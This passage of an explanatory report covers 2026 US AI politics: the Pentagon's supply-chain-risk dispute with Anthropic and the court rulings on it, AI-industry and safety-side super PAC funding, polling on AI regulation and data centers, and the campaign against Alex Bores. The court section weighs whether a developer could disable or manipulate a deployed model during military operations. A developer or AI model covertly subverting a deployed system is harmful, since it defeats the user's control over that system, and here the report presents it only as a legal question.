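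Kwon's reason justifies some of the questions. A group that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect to be asked whether one of the parties paid for it, and Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, another recipient. But Kwon's reason does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53, which had almost nothing to do with Musk's claims. OpenAI was seeking changes to California's rules at the time, so those messages would have been useful to its lobbyists. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

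Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas could make its critics more cautious. Legal fees that are minor for OpenAI can take up much of a small nonprofit's budget, and a legislator's aide may write less freely to a campaigner if OpenAI's lawyers could obtain the messages.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 Anthropic had a far more damaging fight with the Pentagon, over a contract rather than a safety law. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

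In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. For example, the government can legally buy records about people one at a time, but an AI model could combine millions of them into profiles of everyone.

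Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and defense contractors. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

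Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even on unrelated work. Less than a week later, after Hegseth had formalized the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

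Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", language that came from the dispute over AI safety. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei listed Anthropic's support for AI regulation among the reasons the Pentagon disfavored it. But Michael's four-page justification dealt with the contract terms, the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude, and what he called the company's hostile behavior in the press.

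TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress, trade groups that had fought Anthropic over safety law, all joined briefs supporting the company here, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They could consistently oppose a state safety law and object to a government punishing a supplier for its contract terms.

Anthropic's refusal is only weak evidence of why its leaders supported SB 53. The company risked a great deal of money by refusing, and some of its admirers may see that as proof that it is sincere about safety in general. But its leaders could be principled about weapons and still be calculating about competitors.

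### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a separate court.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
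| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, the judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The main technical question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and the undisputed evidence was that it could not. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

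The D.C. Circuit looked further ahead, to the newer versions of Claude that the Pentagon would need. Anthropic decides how to train each version, so it could build its own limits into them. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He did not dispute the California ruling under the narrower law. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

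Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought "manipulate" in this law meant deception or subversion, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat. Her concern applies well beyond AI, since most software comes with terms of use.

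The two courts reached different outcomes, but neither doubted that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere, and neither found that the government had punished Anthropic for backing SB 53. The California judge focused instead on the company's criticism of the government's views on military AI.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

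### The White House changes its mind

The rest of the government soon stopped treating Anthropic as an enemy. By April, senior White House officials were discussing Mythos, the company's new model, with Amodei, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. The California judge saw this as further evidence that nobody really feared sabotage.

Relations broke down again in June, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. The dispute took those models offline, according to Reuters' *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports* (2026). Within days Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic's competitors had little reason to welcome the episode, because by July the White House was also deciding which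 companies could use OpenAI's new models, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, did much of the work to repair the relationship. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had done what the administration asked (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*). That week, Brown publicly praised Trump's support for data centers. Later that month, Trump had a private dinner with Amodei but still rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

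The Pentagon's lawyers continued to defend the claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and on September 25 they won in the D.C. Circuit. Four days later, Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House accord on AI safety.

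## Who paid for the election campaigns

Amodei signed the accord five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, and by then he had given $1 million to one side of the election fight over AI. Two networks of super PACs were spending on candidates for Congress. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation, and Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Both networks announced totals well above those in their federal filings, and neither has disclosed where all its money came from.

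### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry collects a very large sum, spends some of it to punish candidates who oppose the rules it wants, and gives some to friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was skeptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (CNBC, 2026) put Fairshake's spending at $200 million and noted that a major cryptocurrency bill later became law.

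A fund like this can influence politicians before anyone spends it. A senator who has just watched a colleague lose an election may decide to leave the industry alone, provided the senator knows how much the fund has. The people who run the fund therefore have a reason to announce the largest total they can.

Some of the same people were involved in Fairshake and Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders. The other was Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital consulting firm.

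### An arm for each party and a nonprofit

The parent committee, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the network's money and passes much of it to two other super PACs. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts Think Big's spending at $18.5 million and American Mission's at $16.3 million. A fourth committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. It didn't start advertising until mid-October and spent $2.5 million. The parent also sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

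The investor Ron Conway's donations suggest why a network would want separate arms. Conway, a major Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that he broke with it angrily in 2024 after it bought $12 million of advertising for Brown's Republican opponent. In October 2025 he gave $500,000 to Think Big. A company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Each donor could support one party's candidates, but the separation is partly for show, because Conway's donation to Think Big let the parent group spend more of its own money on Republicans.

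The network's advertising arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. It can run an advertisement claiming that a named legislator's AI bill will destroy jobs and asking viewers to call the legislator's office. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it generally has to tell the government only how much it raised in total, once a year, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. It does not have to name its donors. Voters therefore had no way to check who was paying for the $10 million advertising campaign it announced in late 2025.

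### Pledges and receipts

Leading the Future announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. In January 2026 it said that its whole network, including its nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the total in its super PACs' January filings at $50.8 million.

Almost all of it came from four people. The table lists the main gifts to the network's super PACs.

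| Donor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million, August 22 | $12.5 million, February 11 |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million, August 22 | $12.5 million, February 11 |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million, September 12 | None |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million, September 12 | None |
| Ron Conway | $500,000, October 21 | None |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | $250,000 | None |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | None |

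The difference between $125 million and about $51 million is about $74 million. The nonprofits, which do not report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), held some of this money. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, while its super PACs reported $49.6 million, so other parts of the network presumably held about $20 million.

The remaining $54 million or so had probably not yet arrived. The nonprofits are much less likely to have spent it within five months of the launch, since Build American AI had planned to spend only about $10 million on advertising by the spring. Leading the Future had also said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave their second $25 million that February. If the network counted both sums as already raised, they explain nearly all of the remainder.

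The Brockmans did not make the second $25 million donation that Leading the Future had told The New York Times to expect in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a private message that he had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this on September 30. Meanwhile, the network had raised its announced total to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

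Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave 99 percent of the roughly $76 million in gifts that Citation Needed lists. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million, but this appears to count twice a $5 million transfer to Think Big from its parent.

### OpenAI and its president's money

Brockman said he had made his donations in a personal capacity, but some OpenAI employees saw them as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

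On June 1, 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group spoke for it. The company also criticized astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

The law distinguishes between the company and its president, and no filing contradicts OpenAI's account. But the distinction matters less to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill, who would know that the president of the best-known AI company had given a third of the network's reported funds.

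Some employees gave to the other side. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers had founded with the support of tech workers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave it $200,000 and gave the same amount to another committee that supported Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). His two gifts together came to less than 2 percent of what the Brockmans gave.

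### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must also report whom they pay. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of election law, filed a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding this information. It described the complaint in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

Think Big reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their official addresses. By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware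 companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

A committee may hire a contractor that hires other contractors, but the Campaign Legal Center argues that federal law forbids using a shell company to conceal the firms that do the work. If an established agency made the advertisements and Lantern only passed on the money, Think Big should have named the agency. The center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may have wanted to avoid public association with an unpopular cause, or with a network that works for both parties.

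The complaint is about payments the network made and does not allege that these companies hid any donors. A company only weeks old is unlikely to have produced millions of dollars' worth of advertising by itself, but nobody has shown which firms did the work. An official finding may be years away because the FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and in May it had had too few for more than a year, NOTUS reported.

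### Meta's money in the states

As news of Leading the Future broke in August 2025, Meta announced that it would spend tens of millions of dollars through its own new super PAC in California to support candidates who favored lighter regulation of technology, especially AI. The focus on state politics made sense because California was then writing SB 53 and Congress had just failed to override state laws.

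Committees that work only in state elections report to state regulators, so Meta's money does not appear in the federal totals for either network. Meta's announcement was also only a pledge, and after the Brockmans' missing $25 million, it seems wise not to add pledges to money received. But Meta's role was easy to see because Meta itself had announced the committee.

### Public First and its donors

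Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. The network is structured like its rival, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The main difference is that most of the money goes first to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors.

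Anthropic is the largest publicly known donor, because it announced its gifts. It gave $20 million on February 12, 2026, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. It announced another $20 million on July 21. By then it also wanted the government to be able to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

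Anthropic (2026) announced in July that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and Reuters reported at the time that the money would back candidates who supported regulation. A spokesman for the group confirmed the restriction to CNBC in early July.

The condition probably limits Public First Action's election spending less than it seems to. Suppose the group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic then pays for the education, the group can spend all of the other donors' $20 million on elections without breaking its promise. Tax law also bars such a nonprofit from making election campaigns its main activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it can spend on candidates.

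The nonprofit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the source, so voters can learn very little from it about who originally gave the money.

Individual donors are easier to trace. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the same quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from Amodei. His company's restriction did not apply to his donation. The committee passed nearly all of what it raised on to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

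### Which side was richer and which was more open

Leading the Future raised more, but by the end of June the two networks had spent similar amounts on candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known source | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million | Anthropic, $40 million, half of it given in July |
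| Main recipient of donations | A super PAC, which must name its donors | A nonprofit, which need not |
| Super PAC cash at the end of June | $31.5 million in the parent alone | About $2.1 million in all three |
| Spent on candidates by the end of June | More than $24 million | About $20 million |

Based on the cash figures, Axios wrote that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. But on June 30, two weeks before those filings came out, Public First Action had announced that it had raised the $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). A super PAC's accounts don't include the nonprofit's money until the nonprofit transfers it.

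Public First was less open about its donors than Leading the Future. Named donors account for about $76 million of the $140 million that Leading the Future announced, and part of the rest was probably pledges. At the end of June, Anthropic's first gift made up a quarter of Public First's total, and more than $50 million had come from donors the group had not named. Carson told CNBC that these donors included employees of OpenAI and Google, but nobody can check how much those employees gave without a list. Safety advocates can fairly criticize Build American AI for hidden money in politics, but the same criticism applies to Public First Action.

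Leading the Future disclosed its spending less fully than Public First did, if the Campaign Legal Center is right about the Delaware companies. It also appears, from the public figures, to have depended more on a few donors. Public First may depend on a few rich people too, and its structure makes that impossible to rule out.

Smaller groups added to the secrecy about funding. David Sacks backed one of them, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. It is another nonprofit, so its filing requirements also differ from a super PAC's.

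### The donors' second thoughts

By the fall of 2026, two of OpenAI's leaders had become less enthusiastic about this kind of politics. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions, and in his June message he said he felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for OpenAI's staff. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for his decision to stop giving.

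In October Altman told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was not working. The conservative site Townhall covered the remark in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Altman is not among the network's main reported donors, so he was criticizing other people's spending, including that of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given twice as much as the Brockmans, did not publicly back away from the spending.

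On November 30, after the elections, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

This resembles the ban on unreasonably risky releases that Bores had put in the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul had it rewritten. According to CNBC, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for that stricter version. Brockman could hold both positions consistently, since the network said it objected to separate rules in each state. But an agreement among laboratories would bind only those that chose to join, while Bores's original bill would have applied to every large developer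 that released a frontier model in New York.

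## Did voters share the backlash's view of AI?

Both sides said the public agreed with them. In November 2025, David Sacks argued that wealthy donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. A year later, after the midterm elections, Brad Carson of Public First called the results an "AI earthquake" and said voters wanted rules for AI and data centers, as Curi (2026) reported in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*. Polls support Carson on the general wish for rules, but they also show that very few people voted mainly because of AI. The local measures on the ballot concerned where companies may build data centers, which has little to do with how companies test their models.

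### Concern about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to SSRS (2026). Another 37 percent felt both equally, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021.

Pew's June 2025 survey, quoted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI. In earlier years, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. Republican officials who dismissed worry about AI were therefore disagreeing with about half of their party's voters.

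Many of the same people expect good things from AI. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, described an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adults from May 29 to June 1, 2026. A majority thought AI would open new possibilities and relieve suffering, but three-quarters thought it could not make ethical decisions. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

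Pew's question does not reveal what people are concerned about. Someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears human extinction would give the same answer.

### Support for regulation

In September 2024, before the backlash was well under way, YouGov found that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation. The memo also cites a Gallup survey published a year later, in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that worries about losing to China in technology and had no obvious reason to favor that result.

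In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8 percent thought it had done too much, the position closest to Marc Andreessen's. Fox News (2026) found that large majorities favored putting the public interest ahead of innovation.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
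| Gallup, published September 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Fox News, May 15–18, 2026, 1,002 voters | Protecting the public interest comes before innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% |

In every survey, a smaller share of Republicans than Democrats chose the answer that favored regulation or caution, but most Republicans still chose it. The gap was widest on Annenberg's question, perhaps because people were judging the government's record while a Republican was president.

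Poll questions that leave out the drawbacks of regulation make it easy to support. In the Gallup survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but Andreessen Horowitz could have agreed with that, since the firm wanted prosecutors to enforce existing laws. Questions that include the risk opponents warn about are a better test. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported a poll with a more explicit tradeoff. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, about stricter rules that might give up America's lead, and a majority still chose the rules.

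That answer contradicts JD Vance's argument in Paris, though many voters do not believe the United States is ahead in AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure.

### Distrust of companies and of government

People can want regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted February 17–23, 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies could develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026).

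This distrust gives the backlash some support, since its leaders had long argued that officials would regulate AI badly. But the distrust seems to depend partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal between the parties. By March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Pew surveyed about 3,600 people, according to Mahoning Matters. A Democrat who doubts that Trump's officials would regulate AI well may still want Congress to pass a safety law.

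### Polls that campaigners and companies paid for

Much of the polling on whether federal law should override state AI laws comes from groups that have taken a position on the issue. *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight, cites a poll the group ran with Morning Consult in December 2025. In that poll, 57 percent supported states' ability to make AI laws and 24 percent opposed it.

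The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. According to the Star-Telegram, 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported a formal government review of powerful models before release. Such a review is closer to what safety advocates propose than anything in the independent surveys, but the institute is one of their allies.

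In the same poll, 16 percent would override state laws entirely, half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 percent would let states make their own rules indefinitely. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* stresses how small the first group is and combines the other two to conclude that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But one could equally combine the first two groups, which suggests that about two-thirds might accept a single national standard once Congress had written one. In Annenberg's independent survey, 52 percent likewise wanted the federal government to take the lead. The public seems to have disliked the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules, more than it would dislike the bargains Congress discussed in 2026.

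Climate Power, which opposes many data center projects, said an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). A poll that OpenAI paid for gave a very different impression of how much data centers mattered.

### How 56 percent and 1 percent can both be right

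After the midterms, NBC News reported that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A few days later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that among the things that drove people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

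NBC asked voters to rate how much each issue mattered, so they could give several issues the same high rating. Lundry (2026) lists the results in *Data Center Doldrums*. AI and data centers were crucial for 23 percent of voters and a major factor for another 33 percent. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90 percent, the cost of living for 89 percent, the war in Iran for 74 percent and immigration enforcement for 73 percent. Across the five issues, these shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of them crucial or major.

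Buchanan did not give the exact wording of Cygnal's question, but the phrase "bottom option" suggests that people picked from a list. When each person can pick only one issue, even the leading issue may get a modest share. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), the top concern was inflation and the economy, at 23 percent. A voter who cared most about prices and also disliked a planned data center would count toward NBC's 56 percent but not Cygnal's 1 percent.

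The two pollsters may also have asked about different things. Buchanan was talking about AI. Lundry describes NBC's question as covering AI and data centers, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both describe the exit poll result as about "AI data centers". If that was the wording, voters could have called the issue crucial because of their electricity bills, without any opinion about AI models.

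OpenAI's poll of 1,952 registered voters, conducted by the firm TrueDot.ai, included an experiment on wording. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked those who said yes how much. Only 33 percent of this half said yes. OpenAI had an interest in the lower number, but because the halves were assigned at random, the 24-point gap is good evidence that many people will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes it did.

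The 1 percent is also close to other results. In TrueDot's poll, 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue, which ranked 14th of 15, and 3 percent did so in an NBC poll before the election. The high figures from different news organizations are not independent. NBC, CBS and the Associated Press had planned to share one survey by SSRS, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections*. The AP's version covered about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and about a quarter of them called AI data centers crucial.

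Reason argued that single-choice questions understate the effect, because people angry about data centers are often angry about electricity prices and would pick the cost of living. That is plausible, and it would mean a politician could win over many of those voters by lowering their bills without regulating AI.

### The local votes on data centers

Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted 41 local measures on data centers that voters in ten states decided on November 3, 2026. Opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 47 measures and 46 wins for opponents. More towns were due to vote in December, including Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data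 centers in 2026*).

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned data centers outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Wilmington, about 80 percent voted to undo the rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Across Lundry's 47 measures, supporters of restrictions won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

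A measure usually reached the ballot because residents were already fighting a project, so these towns were not a random sample of the country. But national surveys found similar opposition. In the CBS exit poll, 76 percent opposed a data center in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. Voters object much more to data centers near their homes. In a Stockton University poll cited by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

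The word "AI" in a poll question may also affect the answers. In May 2026 Gallup found that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about "a new data center" and found 49 percent in favor and 40 percent against. The samples differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. If the wording explains much of the gap, some of the opposition comes from dislike of AI and not only from worry about noise and water.

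### Why opposing a data center is not supporting safety rules

A ban on data centers in Granville does not require any company to test a model, publish a safety plan or hold back a dangerous release. A company can train the same model in another state, and the ban would also cover a data center used for streaming films. Someone who wants strict testing of AI might still welcome a data center for the tax revenue.

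People's stated reasons were mostly local. In TrueDot's poll, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers. Harms from AI, strain on the power grid and water use each drew 13 to 15 percent. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that effects on community life mattered more than electricity bills. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connected the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution and to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organizers.

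The clearest evidence that the public viewed AI and data centers differently is a University of Wisconsin survey from June 2026. CCCR (2026) found the public neutral about AI on several measures, including its safety, but strongly negative about building data centers. Democrats, Republicans and independents all disliked them.

However, Persily thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" and worried about surveillance. Fewer data centers would also leave laboratories with less computing power, which could slow the training of larger models. Curi reported that nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could face delays after the elections. Some safety advocates would welcome a slowdown, but a delayed model can still be dangerous if nobody tests it properly.

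### What the public endorsed

Most Americans, including most Republicans, favored caution and government rules on AI in general. Only a small minority shared the backlash's view on that question. But independent pollsters did not ask people to choose between a license and a reporting rule, or to set a threshold for computing power, and no state put a frontier safety law on the ballot in November. Safety advocates could therefore cite public support for regulation in general, but not for a particular bill.

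Voters gave politicians little reason to treat AI safety as urgent. A senator who voted against a testing requirement would be opposing majority opinion, but few constituents would switch candidates over that vote alone. The industry could hope to keep AI a low priority for voters by paying for ads about immigration or the cost of living instead.

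## What the election money achieved

In its most expensive race, Leading the Future advertised about immigration instead of AI. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his June 2026 primary to another supporter of the law. In November, most of the candidates the network backed in close races lost. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in the same election, so it is hard to tell how much the AI money mattered.

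### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future named Bores, a candidate there, as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Governor Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores wrote that the network's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

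The early advertisements concerned Alex Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator of one as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Another claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) confirmed that Palantir had an ICE contract while he worked there. Bores said he never worked on it and had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. The known facts supported a complaint about his employer, but not the claim that he had personally built tools for deportation.

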